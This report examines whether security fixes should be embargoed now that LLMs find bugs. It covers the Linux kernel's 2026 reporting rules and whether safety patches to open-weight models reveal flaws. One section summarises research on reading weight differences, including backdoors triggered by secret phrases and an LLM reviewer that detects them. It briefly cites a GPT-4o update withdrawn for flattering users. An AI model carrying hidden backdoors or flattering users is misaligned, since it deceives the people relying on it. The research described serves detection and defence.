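All these figures describe flaws that attackers exploited, which are a small minority. Among flaws disclosed by the companies that later joined Project Glasswing, Mosk found that attackers had exploited 1.4% within a month of disclosure, including those already under attack by then. After the companies gained access to the model, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese companies without access, while the number of exploited flaws did not change. Most of the fall came from flaws that attackers were already using at disclosure, so it provides little evidence about attackers who begin with a public fix.

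## Should security fixes be prepared in secret or in the open?

On 28 April 2026, the day before the Copy Fail announcement, Jeremy Stanley of OpenStack asked readers of oss-security whether embargoes still made sense. Researchers were using large language models (LLMs) to search his projects' code, and the reports seemed endless. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) wrote that he was tempted to assume others could easily find any flaw an LLM had found, and to stop handling such flaws in secret.

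The thread ran for almost a month. Most of it was about AI, but participants also returned to an older disagreement about how much a project should hide while it fixes a flaw.

### Keep the code private until release

Based on their Firefox study, Barth and colleagues recommended that developers put security fixes in a private release branch, a separate line of the code that only trusted testers can read, and merge them into the public repository on the day users receive the update. They did not expect disguising the fixes better to work, because in their simulation even a reader who chose patches at random found some of the fixes early.

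A private branch would not have hidden that someone had reported a flaw, because outsiders could still tell that a bug page was closed. Barth and colleagues thought this information alone would be of little use to an attacker.

Mozilla had a practical reason to work in public, though. Its developers put each fix in the central public repository first, ran automated tests there for new bugs and slowdowns, and merged the fix into the release branches only after it passed. With a private branch, Mozilla would have had to run those tests in private and do without the volunteers who tried the nightly builds.

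The Linux kernel's developers similarly say in their security policy that a small closed group is less likely to find the best fix, because it may overlook legitimate uses of the code and can do only limited testing. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, describes the checks that a fix sent privately misses. Several teams responsible for parts of the kernel automatically test patches posted to the public lists and hold back any that fail. An automated reviewer called Sashiko also reads the postings. The developers end up posting private fixes to the lists anyway.

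Barth and colleagues measured how much exposure public fixes could cause, and preparing fixes in a private branch would remove most of it. The effect of losing public testing is known mainly from experience. Stenberg believed that too little public testing was one reason curl had shipped defective security fixes, but he was judging his own project and had nothing to compare it with. If Kim was right that the Dirty Frag fix introduced a new flaw, public review doesn't guarantee a sound fix either.

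The drawbacks of secrecy probably also depend on the project. Git's developers keep their fixes private until release day, which seems to work for them. The kernel receives more than 200 commits a day and runs on far more kinds of hardware than any closed group of testers is likely to own.

### Publish the fix and withhold its meaning

The kernel's developers have long preferred to publish a fix and say little about its purpose. In June 2008 Willy Tarreau, who now helps handle the kernel's security reports, wrote on the news site LWN.net that Torvalds left CVE numbers and instructions for reproducing a bug out of his commits because he thought they would help attackers. PaXTeam (2008), in *The core issue*, replied that attackers would spot the flaws whatever the commit message said, and recalled a flaw made public in 2006 for which at least two private attacks had supposedly existed for a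 year. If so, attackers knew of the flaw long before the public did, though they may not have learned of it from a commit. In July 2008 Torvalds (2008), in *Linux 2.6.25.10*, wrote that he did not embargo security fixes any more than ordinary ones.

Tarreau (2026) defended much the same practice in the 2026 thread. He wrote that he removed unneeded details from commit messages, merged the fix and issued a release. He thought embargoes "now play against security", because users stay exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem while the project waits. Issuing the release promptly removes one weakness of a quiet fix, the period when anyone can read it but ordinary users can't yet install it.

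Demi Marie Obenour wondered whether some projects would go further and stop making releases, so that everyone used the latest development code. Tarreau expected this to cause more problems than it solved. A separate stable version reassures users and lets developers take risks in the development branch they would otherwise have to avoid.

Yves-Alexis Perez objected that trimming commit messages also hides security fixes from the people who package the software for others. He wrote that packagers have no time to study every commit of every project and "definitely miss things here and there without a heads up". The distributions missed the Copy Fail fix in this way.

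Kroah-Hartman (2026) answered that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act would help. He wrote that all projects would have to report their security fixes to the EU by the end of 2027, and that Perez could work from that feed. Santiago Ruano Rincón pointed out that the reporting duties would start earlier, on 11 September 2026. Kroah-Hartman replied that the September date applied only to manufacturers, and predicted a "slow trickle" of reports from them. He expected the "real flood" in December 2027, when the duty would reach open-source projects that have a "steward" under the law.

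Kroah-Hartman did not say how soon after a fix these reports would be due, or who could read them. If anyone could read the reports as soon as a fix appeared, attackers would get the information that the developers had left out of the commit message.

Saying less about a fix makes it harder for software to recognise, since the small model that Loose and colleagues tested did much worse without commit messages. It is less clear how long this delays an attack, because the Copy Fail and Dirty Frag fixes fared so differently.

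### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Hiding a fix, or its purpose, protects users only from people who would have learned of the flaw by reading the fix. Others can find the flaw by searching the faulty code, which is also public. Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) argued in the thread that an LLM will give similar results to anyone who asks it a similar question, so maintainers should treat the flaws it finds as already publicly known. Bachmeyer wrote that the second person to find a flaw may be honest and send the maintainers a duplicate report, or may be an attacker and use it against users while the project is still keeping it secret.

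Several people reported that such duplicate reports were common. Clemens Lang saw independent groups using LLMs report the same flaw within the embargo period. Kroah-Hartman wrote that duplicates for the kernel were arriving within the few days it took to merge a fix.

Tarreau gave the most detailed figures. In early April the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, perhaps 10 a week over the previous year, and 5 to 10 a day since January. Tarreau said that most of the reports since January were correct and that duplicates were appearing daily, which had never happened before. On 6 May, in a discussion of the kernel's documentation, Tarreau (2026) mentioned up to three reports of the same flaw within two days. On 8 May he wrote that there had been about one duplicate a day during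 the previous week.

If the list was still receiving 5 to 10 reports a day in May, one duplicate a day would mean that between a tenth and a fifth of reports were duplicates. This is a rough estimate. The number of daily reports may have grown since April, which would make the share smaller. But the count also leaves out anyone who found a flaw and did not report it, including attackers.

Stanley passed on an objection from colleagues who wanted to keep embargoes. They said public LLM services are slow and expensive, so claiming that others can trivially find a flaw with them amounts to saying that someone with enough time and money can find any flaw. Tarreau thought determination mattered more than the model's strength, since a researcher could run a small model several times and help it dig further. He had asked a model on his own computer to look for one class of bug in all of the kernel's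 networking code, and it found a flaw that had recently become public, without any hint. This was a single test, and he did not mention how many false alarms the model raised.

ROI AI (2026), which posted from a company's sales address, doubted that duplicates were common. It had reported a dozen flaws to OpenStack and wrote that Stanley had not called any of them a duplicate. Bachmeyer answered that many projects now throw away AI-written reports without replying, so the lack of a reply is weak evidence. He also suspected that the messages came from a machine promoting a product. Either way, a dozen reports to one project are too few to show how common duplicates are.

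The figures on the other side come from the Linux kernel, which many people examine. Lucas Holt (2026), who works on the small operating system MidnightBSD, pointed out in the thread that an LLM's ability to find a flaw doesn't mean that anyone is looking. Many people are more likely to search large, popular projects, and nobody in the thread offered a count of duplicates for a small one.

Stanley also worried that the companies behind public LLM services train their models on customers' prompts and the models' answers. A maintainer who asked such a service to help with an embargoed fix might in effect be disclosing it to the service's other users. Kroah-Hartman believed that this was already happening and that it made the data "totally public". Stanley's colleagues disagreed. They said that some business contracts forbid such use, and that new data takes about six months to reach a model,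 while OpenStack's embargoes last 90 days at most. Neither side named a flaw that had leaked this way. The worry still affected how people worked, because many OpenStack maintainers had come to rely on LLMs and resisted being told not to use them for embargoed fixes.

### Keep embargoes, but make them very short

Stanley asked whether shorter embargoes would reduce the risk that somebody else finds the flaw. A calculation shows why they might. Suppose that each week there is a 10% chance that another person finds a secret flaw, whatever happened in earlier weeks. The chance that nobody has found it after *n* weeks is then 0.9ⁿ. The table shows the chance that somebody has found it by the end of the embargo, with a second column for a project that fewer people examine.

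| Length of embargo | 10% chance each week | 1% chance each week |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 10% | 1% |
| 14 days | 19% | 2% |
| 90 days | 74% | 12% |

The weekly chances are invented, but the kernel's duplicates suggest that its real weekly chance is at least as high as in the first column. A 90-day embargo on such a project would probably fail to keep the flaw from others, while a one-week embargo would usually succeed. For a little-examined project, even 90 days might be fairly safe.

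To be useful, an embargo has to last at least as long as it takes to make the fix. Holt thought a few days would be nice, though he did not want 90. His release process takes a few hours, and he first needs time to write and test the patch, even if an AI helps. Someone who maintains a small project as a hobby and learns of a public flaw during the workday can't do anything until the evening. Holt thought a recent report about rsync could have waited a few days before going public.

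Holt wanted people who insisted on publishing at once to have their AI write a possible patch too. Brian May (2026) urged caution because a simple patch that looks good can hide a serious security problem, citing Debian's 2006 change to the encryption library OpenSSL. A hobbyist who receives a machine-written patch still has to find time to check it.

Another argument is that a few days make little difference either way. PaXTeam (2012), in *How long should security embargoes be?*, wrote that users are vulnerable for as long as they run the faulty code, which is usually much longer than any embargo. In the invented image library, 14 of the 24 days of exposure came after the advisory. But counting days this way treats them all as equally dangerous, and a day when any attacker can read about the flaw is probably worse than one when only a few people know of it.

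Half of the embargoes on Openwall's closed lists in 2026 ended in under a week, which shows that short embargoes are practical. Openwall does not record whether anyone was attacked during an embargo, so its figures can't show whether a three-day embargo protects users better than a ten-day one. That comparison depends on reasoning like the calculation above.

### Treat what AI tools find as already public

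Stanley's more drastic idea was to skip the embargo and make each report public as soon as it arrives. He said this would let his projects draw on help from a much wider group than the overworked coordinators and security specialists. It would also leave fewer secrets to leak by accident. The reports that the Zero Day Initiative apparently sent to a public list by mistake in October included two kernel flaws rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, according to Slashdot's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* (2026).

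Alan Coopersmith (2026) of Oracle noted that other maintainers receiving similarly large numbers of reports seemed to agree with Stanley. He listed the maintainers of the kernel and of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, programs that look up internet addresses. These are all widely used projects, where duplicate reports are most likely.

ROI AI called the idea absurd. It argued that private reports let volunteers deal with flaws on their own schedule, while public ones put them under time pressure and help attackers. Bachmeyer replied that secrecy also has drawbacks, which can delay a patch, and that it brings no benefit if an attacker with the same tool has already found the flaw. He sees a duplicate report as a reason to drop the embargo and work faster.

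Joshua Peisach, who had no obvious commercial interest, made a similar objection on the kernel's mailing list. He accepted that a flaw in public code is public in theory, but said that people still have to look for it, and that announcing it immediately alerts many more people. Tarreau answered that if an LLM found a flaw, others can find it with an LLM too. He added, without giving evidence, that criminals had probably been using such flaws for weeks or months.

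Both may be right about different flaws. If a tenth of the kernel's reports have a duplicate within days, announcing those flaws immediately does little extra harm, but most of the others may still be known only to the person who reported them. The maintainers can't tell which kind a flaw is when it is first reported.

Publishing reports may also discourage people from sending them. ROI AI complained that OpenStack had made one of its reports public and wrote that it would not have reported the flaw had it known this would happen. This is one vendor's reaction, and nobody in the thread tried to measure how many reporters would feel the same. Duplicate reports have been roughly counted, but nobody compared attacks on flaws published at once with attacks on flaws kept under embargo, so the case for publishing at once rests on argument.

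### The kernel's new rules

The kernel's developers adopted the idea quickly. On 3 May 2026 Tarreau had proposed a text explaining which bugs deserve private handling. Torvalds replied on 6 May that he wanted to go further and make all security bugs found by AI public as a rule. He argued that a bug someone can find with more or less standard tools is not a secret, and that keeping bugs private only makes them harder to deal with. He admitted that the state of his inbox might be influencing him.

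Tarreau considered this "only 99.9% true", because a researcher who had worked hard with a tool, or been very lucky, might have found something nobody else would. He wanted to leave room for such people, but he recognized that most reporters wrongly believed they had done something exceptional.

Kroah-Hartman agreed with Torvalds on 8 May. He wanted general bug reports to go to the public lists, but without a full reproducer (the code or steps that trigger the bug). Tarreau drafted a new paragraph the same day, and Kroah-Hartman approved it. On 12 May Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, accepted the change, which Tarreau had summarised as "AI is public, from Linus and Greg".

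Under the new text, anyone who had identified a bug with AI assistance "must treat it as public". The text acknowledged that a reporter might have valid reasons to think otherwise but made no exception. Reporters were to send the report to a public list and note that a reproducer existed, which maintainers could request privately.

By September the policy had become inconsistent. It now instructed AI assistants preparing reports to address the patch to the maintainers and a public list, but the report and the reproducer only to the maintainers. Elsewhere, the policy still had the report going to a public list.

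Tarreau prepared a revision that resolved this, and Torvalds merged it shortly before Linux 7.4-rc5, a test version of the kernel. Pogorelec (2026), in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*, quotes Tarreau's explanation that earlier versions had discussed some topics "in a somewhat inconsistent way". The revision consists of 14 patches, according to Rudra, and the largest only reorders paragraphs. For bugs found with AI, the main differences from May are these:

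| | Text of May 2026 | Revision for Linux 7.4-rc5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | Public, if the reporter has one | Public, with a description of the bug |
| Report | Public mailing list | Maintainers only |
| Reproducer | Private, if maintainers ask for it | Private, sent with the report |

The commit message must also leave out how to exploit the bug. In the private message, the reporter points to the public patch so that maintainers can match the two. Reporters who follow this procedure "will never be blamed for it".

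A private route remains for other serious flaws. It is meant for urgent bugs that are easy to exploit, affect correctly configured systems and threaten many users, though people who are unsure may also use it. Secrecy there usually lasts at most seven days. The policy in force in September allowed delay only to give people time to test the fix and distribute it widely. Developers will probably drop a report if the reporter leaves their questions unanswered for more than seven days.

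The kernel's developers have therefore combined two positions in the debate by treating bugs found by AI as public while still withholding part of what they mean. The reason given in their policy is that keeping such a bug private "would protect nobody", but the figures don't support so strong a claim. Secrecy would protect users from any attacker who had not yet found the bug, and Tarreau's counts suggest that many bugs aren't found a second time within days.

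It is also unclear how much withholding the reproducer protects users. The kernel's own policy notes that AI tools can often generate one, and an outsider could ask such a tool to do so from the public fix. Tarreau hopes only to slow down unskilled attackers, who in his opinion do the most damage, and assumes that serious criminals don't need the help. Kroah-Hartman made the same distinction in 2022. Rudra thinks the procedure looks promising but expects it will take a few more kernel releases to judge how well it works.

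### When nobody can repair the flaw quickly

All of these proposals assume that developers can write a fix within days or weeks. Publishing a kernel flaw together with its fix gives defenders something to install, but if the fix will take months, publishing the details before it is ready gives attackers that time to exploit the flaw.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI described a flaw of this kind in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies explained that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no software patch can remove them (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). Organisations have to replace the affected methods with newer standards based on different mathematics, adopted by the US standards agency NIST to resist quantum computers. The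 two companies had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but are now aiming for the first half of 2027, with critical systems finished sooner.

They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. But they have made public that the weaknesses exist, that they pose no immediate threat, and which standards are unaffected.

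This is nearly the reverse of what kernel developers do, which is to publish the fix and say little about the danger, because users can install the fix without understanding it. Anthropic and OpenAI announced the danger but withheld the details, because organisations won't bring forward an expensive replacement unless they know there is a reason to hurry. CERT/CC warns that even a hint can encourage others to look for weaknesses, and the announcement may do that, but the companies could hardly have asked everyone to move faster without hinting at why.

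Somebody else may find the weaknesses before the replacement is finished. According to the statement, American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and it is unclear from the statement whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. Both companies are strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This could make rediscovery harder for their customers, but it can't stop a group with its own capable model.

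The kernel's developers can estimate how often people find the same flaw, because researchers send reports to one list. Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable way to estimate how long their secret will last, because a government that discovered a way to break widely used encryption would probably tell nobody.

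## What does a safety patch to an open-weight model show in public?

People who run an open-weight model themselves can get a safety patch only by downloading new files, so the developer has to publish it. A trace of the patch would help an attacker only if they could see it before the release and work out the flaw from it. Whether they can depends on which files the developer changes and where the work takes place.

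### What a developer can change

The most thorough repair is to retrain the model and publish new weights. It takes less computing to train an adapter, a small extra set of weights that users load alongside the original. The developer can also edit the text files that set how other software runs the model. One of these, the chat template, arranges the user's messages in the format the model learned in training and may include default instructions. Some developers publish a separate filter model that checks prompts or answers for harmful content, and they can update it without changing the main model. A developer can also change only the model card, the page that documents the model, for instance to warn users about a flaw that has no fix yet.

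Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, keeps each model in a repository much like one on GitHub. Every change is a commit, and visitors can start discussion threads. The site shows which lines changed in a text file, but for a large weight file it shows the size and a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. A new hash proves that the file changed but doesn't show how.

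| What changes | What the repository shows | What a reader can learn directly |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | New hashes and a commit message | That the model changed |
| Adapter | A small new file of weights and its settings | Which model it modifies |
| Chat template or default instructions | The old and new text | The new instruction |
| Filter model | New hashes, and any published list of what it checks for | The subjects it covers |
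| Model card | The old and new text | Whatever the developer chose to disclose |

The commit identifier also lets users record exactly which version they ran. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026), a study of software that spreads web traffic across servers, lists an identifier and a download date for each of 15 downloaded models. Twelve came from Unsloth, a company that converts other developers' models into different file formats. Their identifiers therefore point to Unsloth's uploads and don't show when the original developer last changed anything.

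Users of a hosted model, which runs on a company's own servers, have much less information about changes to it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that host their own models and seven that host other people's. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in use was the one described in its safety documents. DeepSeek, for example, has kept the name "deepseek-chat" for its service since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. The paper left out open-weight models with no hosted service, because a company can't quietly replace a file that someone has already downloaded.

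### How much developers explain

A repository can record a change without explaining it. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) examined 52,227 language models. Developers left about 41% of the changes to weight files out of both the version in the model's name and the documentation. Hugging Face has no official system of version numbers, and the researchers counted 148 ways of naming models. Releases labelled as major versions contained more changes on average than minor ones (31 against 10), but the kinds of change didn't differ significantly. Users therefore can't assume that a small step in the version number means a small repair.

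Each release usually has its own repository, so if a developer publishes a patched model as a new release, there may be no single commit that replaces the faulty weights with the repaired ones.

The training data would probably be the most readable part of a safety patch, since it is likely to include examples of the behaviour the developer wants to correct. Only 15.6% of the releases in the study had any information about training data in their repositories. The sample ranges from large companies' models to hobbyists' experiments, so this figure may not describe the most widely used models. The study also did not examine safety repairs separately.

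These habits make it easy to publish a fix quietly. Ramsauer and colleagues could pick out secret kernel fixes because almost every other kernel change had a public history. On Hugging Face, unexplained changes to weights are so common that observers can infer little about the reason for any one of them.

The change may still be easy to notice. According to *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023), most models receive few commits, and the median commit changes two files. Someone watching one popular model would have far less to read than someone watching the kernel, which receives about 215 commits a day. The person watching the model would see that new weights had arrived but would not know their purpose.

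*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a "Safety Card" that sites would display separately from a model's general documentation. The card would be an obvious place for developers to announce a safety repair and, like a software advisory, for anyone to look for recent flaws.

### Three lines of code and 14 gigabytes of numbers

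Suppose the fix to the invented image library is three lines that check a picture's stated size before the program opens it. Anyone who reads the diff learns which part of the program was faulty and what it failed to check. An experienced reader may need little else to understand the flaw.

New weights are much harder to read than a code diff. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, is a 14 GB file of numbers. Retraining may change nearly all of them slightly, and the file doesn't include reasons for the changes. Someone with both versions can subtract one from the other, but the result is another 7 billion numbers. Code can be obscure too. Loose and colleagues found that the sign of a security fix often lay outside the diff, but their experts could study the surrounding program, which people had written for others to read.

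A patch can be far smaller than the model. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposed repairing models between major releases with a learned prefix, a short block of numbers that the user's software places in front of every prompt. The prefix works like 50 extra words, except that the numbers don't have to match real words. The researchers trained each prefix to make a faulty model imitate a safer one. The table compares the sizes of a prefix and two adapters for Llama-2-7B, an older model with about 7 billion parameters, assuming 2 bytes for each number.

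| Patch | Numbers in the patch | Approximate size | Reduction in toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prefix | 0.2 million | 0.4 MB | 69% |
| Small adapter | 2.5 million | 5 MB | 69% |
| Larger adapter | 40 million | 80 MB | 73% |

The prefix was about as effective as an adapter with 12 times as many parameters. Prefixes also reduced gender bias. In a test with 320 harmful requests, patched models resisted about as well as the safer models they were trained to imitate.

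Combining patches was harder. When Arif and colleagues averaged a prefix for toxic language with one for gender bias, the model produced toxic text for every test prompt, as it had before any patch. The best alternative was to train one prefix on both problems in turn, but this raised the share of prompts that led to toxic text from 43% to 58%. Issuing small patches one after another might therefore weaken earlier repairs. The method also requires a safer model to imitate, and the researchers tested it in experiments, not in a product with real users.

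A prefix is small enough to email, but it is a block of numbers rather than text. Arif and colleagues usually started its training from a written instruction, such as a request for safe responses, and training then changed the numbers. They measured how well the patches worked but did not examine whether an outsider could tell what a patch was meant to correct.

Text files are different because people can read changes to them as they would read changes to code. If a developer adds a default instruction to refuse a particular kind of request, readers can infer that the model had probably been granting such requests. A vaguer instruction would reveal less but might also be less effective. When Arif and colleagues simply told the models to generate safe responses, toxicity fell only slightly. They did not test more specific instructions, so it is unclear how much a developer would have to reveal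 in a template for it to be effective.

An update to a filter model can change both its documentation and its weights. A new category in the documentation reveals the subject as plainly as a new instruction does. If the developer changes only the weights, outsiders will find the update as hard to interpret as any other weight change.

### What researchers can recover by comparing versions

Several research groups have nevertheless partly worked out what a weight change was for by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. They have been best at identifying the general subject of the fine-tuning.

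Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned for a single purpose, such as believing a false fact or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on ordinary web text unrelated to that purpose and compared the two models' activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it reads. An AI agent that had this comparison and could send the models five prompts identified the broad purpose of 91% of the fine-tuned models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified 39%, even with 50 prompts.

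Details were harder to recover. The agent with the comparison scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent. The traces also depended on how narrow the training was. The broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace. When the researchers mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5.

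Broad training can leave some readable signs. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) compared the weights of public OLMo, Qwen and Llama chat models with those of their originals and found undocumented training priorities. But the results suggest that how a developer packages a repair matters. The subject may be fairly easy to recover if the developer trains only on examples of one failure, and is probably much harder to find if those examples are a small part of a general update.

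Knowing the subject of a patch isn't always enough to know the flaw. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this distinction in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, though not on safety patches. They created 4,760 small weight changes, each making a model bring up a particular topic only when the prompt began with a secret code. They used all but 100 to train an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed.

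On the remaining 100, the descriptions of the topic averaged 4.76 out of 5 for one 4-billion-parameter model. Guesses based on the model's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. When Goel and colleagues trained the adapter to name the secret code instead, it failed in all 100 cases for each of the five models they tested.

Some model flaws resemble the secret code, because the model refuses a request in ordinary wording but grants it in some unusual form. For example, learning that a patch concerns medical advice wouldn't reveal that form. Other flaws resemble the topic, because the model grants plain requests on a subject it should refuse. Learning the subject of such a patch reveals nearly everything needed to exploit the flaw.

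Goel and colleagues' method also did poorly on unfamiliar tasks. An adapter trained to name hidden topics scored 1.25 out of 5 when they used it to summarise news stories that a model had learned, while one trained for that task scored 4.22. They thought larger and more varied training sets might help, but a real patch could differ from the training examples in ways that are hard to foresee.

A year later, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a tool that translates activations directly into sentences. They applied it to four models, each with 20 versions fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. The tool recovered the word for most versions without needing any text from them. It was worse than the best existing methods at detecting models that had learned general bad behavior from narrow training. These are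 still artificial cases with one clear secret to find, whereas a developer's update may change many things at once.

#### Recovering the training data

Other researchers have tried to infer what kind of data a model was trained on. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) trained 36 adapters on 18 datasets from five areas, including medicine and computer code, then tested whether a simple program could identify an adapter's area when its dataset was new to the program. The program was right 61% of the time using activations and 64% using the model's written answers, compared with 20% for guessing. Using summary statistics of the weights, it was right 42% of the time, which could be partly luck because there were only 18 datasets.

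*WARP* (2026) describes a way to estimate the mix of subjects in a model's training data from its weights, and tests it on BERT and GPT-2, which are small by current standards. Both studies recover information that is too coarse to identify a flaw. Their methods could suggest that an update involved a lot of medical text, for example, but not what the model had been getting wrong.

Even when a repair completely removes information from a model, someone who has both the old and new versions can sometimes tell what was removed. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) deleted records from specially built models, using a method that gives the same result as retraining without those records. They could tell which records were gone by comparing a model before and after a deletion, with scores from 0.89 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The weights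 of these models follow from exact formulas, so the result may not apply to language models.

#### An AI reviewer for new weights

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tests perhaps the closest equivalent to code review. Bulut fine-tuned copies of a small model with 270 million parameters. Some contained a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase switches on. In the main test, the backdoor made the model write code that contacted the wrong web address. A script condensed each weight change into one page listing the words the change affected most. A language model then read that page, six example tasks and a description of what the update was supposed to do.

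The language model flagged 40 of the 47 copies with the main backdoor and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean updates. When the description said the new address was intended, the language model flagged only 1 of the 47. On a slightly larger model, with 1 billion parameters, it caught all nine backdoors and flagged none of the 27 clean updates.

The method missed all 48 adapters that contained a backdoor and all 12 updates that changed a single character of an address. A small patch may be harder to read than a large one, at least with this method. Bulut had designed the page with one kind of backdoor in mind, and could not show that the language model did better than a simple set of rules applied to the same page.

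Bulut got better results by running the models. The same reviewer caught 46 of the 47 backdoors and 41 of the 48 adapters when given a page that compared the old and new models' likely outputs on the six example tasks. Rane, too, found a model's answers more informative than statistics about its weights. The advantage of reading the weights is that a reviewer doesn't need to know the secret phrase, but neither study suggests that weights are generally the best place to look.

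A model's outputs can reveal undocumented changes even when its weights are private. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared answers from two versions of Google's hosted model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, and used more mathematical notation. These style changes show up in many ordinary answers, but a safety patch might affect only rare requests, so comparing ordinary answers could easily miss it.

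None of these researchers started with a developer's real safety patch and tried to recover the flaw behind it. Their results show that weights are easier to interpret than a 14 GB file of numbers might seem, but not that an outsider could turn a patch into an attack. Nearly all of them also compared a finished model with an earlier version. Outsiders normally have the earlier version, since copies remain in circulation even if the developer withdraws it, but they can't make the comparison until they also have the new one. If the developer publishes the repaired weights only on release day, what outsiders learn from them resembles what attackers learn from a software fix that users can already install.

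### Does the work happen in public before the release?

The kernel's developers post fixes early so that other people can review and test them, but a company that repairs a model can train and test the new weights on its own computers. If the model's design stays the same, existing software can run the new version, so other projects don't need to prepare for it in public. The company can then publish the weights, template and model card together, as Git's developers do with a security release.

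*On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compared the public histories of 325 model families on Hugging Face and GitHub. GitHub typically holds the code for training a model, and Hugging Face distributes the trained model. Some families appeared on GitHub first, some on Hugging Face first, and some on both within about two weeks.

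Poro-34B, for instance, was on Hugging Face a year before it appeared on GitHub, as one would expect if its developers did most of the work in private. An Indonesian version of the language model BERT, by contrast, was updated first on GitHub. In July and August 2020 its developer updated the model card there, changed the base model in the code and added a training script. The Hugging Face repository did not change until 22 September, when it received only some of these updates.

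Ajibode and colleagues report that changes made on GitHub appeared on Hugging Face an average of 15.82 days later. If a safety fix followed the same course, anyone could read about it on GitHub for about two weeks before people who download the model from Hugging Face received it. The figure is only a rough guide to that risk, because the study compared the timing of activity on the two sites and did not trace individual changes between them. Most of the GitHub work it describes is also ordinary maintenance, and new training code doesn't necessarily lead to new weights.

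Readable changes are common on Hugging Face. About 54% of commits to recently released models there concerned documentation, a category that includes licences, citations and prompt templates. A commit to these files could reveal a planned repair before the new weights are ready. For example, a developer might describe the flaw on the model card, either by mistake or to warn users.

Weights can also become public before training is finished. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* attributes most of the unusually long commit histories to automatic uploads, such as a new copy of the model after every training step. A developer who patched a model with automatic uploads turned on would publish a series of partly trained versions. That seems unlikely at a company with a careful release process but quite possible in a small project.

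None of the three repository studies examined safety repairs separately or measured how long before an announcement the repairs became visible, so they can't show how often such repairs leak, or whether any have leaked. Li and Paxson could measure this for software because a public database linked flaws to their fixes. With 41% of weight changes unexplained, a researcher would struggle even to find the safety repairs across many models.

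In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, but it made the change on its own servers and left no patch for outsiders to examine. Arif and colleagues' prefixes are patches that a user could download, but they came from a laboratory experiment. Neither case provides a sequence of dated public traces like the mailing-list patch, commit and attack for Dirty Frag.

Developers can also share a repair with some people without immediately publishing it to everyone. Tse and colleagues describe releases that only approved users or researchers can download, and staged releases that open access gradually while the developer and outside defenders watch how people adopt the model. A safety patch released this way would go to a small group first, much as a software fix goes to a pre-notification list. That group could discover that the patch fails, or makes the model refuse harmless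 requests, before everyone else installs it. Each member would also get both versions of the model early, and the developer would have to trust them to keep their findings private.

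## Who coordinates when a flaw is found in an open-weight model?

A developer who shares a repaired model with a small group has to decide whom to include and what to ask of them. Linux distributions have Openwall's closed lists for this, which have admission rules and a time limit. These lists can also handle faults in the software that runs a model. For faults in a model's behaviour, most of these arrangements are missing or apply to only one company, although CERT/CC began offering some in 2026.

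### Bugs in the software around a model

LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets other software reach more than 100 language model providers through a single interface. On 13 February 2026 the security company X41 D-Sec found that someone with the right credentials could use it to run commands on the server. *X41 Advisory X41-2026-001* (Vervier, 2026) includes a timeline of the next eight weeks. BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM, acknowledged the report on 18 February and expected to have a fix by the end of the following week. X41 was still asking about the patch on 20 March. It sent an urgent reminder on 24 March, but its email to BerriAI's technical contact bounced.

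The next day X41 contacted Openwall's distros list, which started the 14-day limit. BerriAI acknowledged the report twice more, and on 6 April it asked X41 to resubmit it through GitHub. The limit ran out on 8 April, and X41 published the flaw although there was no patch. Solar Designer thanked Vervier for posting on time. He also added some temporary protections that X41 had listed on its website but left out of the email.

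GitLab's advisory *CVE-2026-40217*, dated 11 May 2026, gives the flaw's CVE number and links to a newer release. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* describes later attempts to exploit the flaw.

The embargo failed to produce a patch in time, but the process was ordinary and did not depend on what any language model did. X41 had somewhere to send the report and a standard scale for rating the flaw (8.7 out of 10). Once the distros list was involved, there was also a deadline that BerriAI could not extend by delaying.

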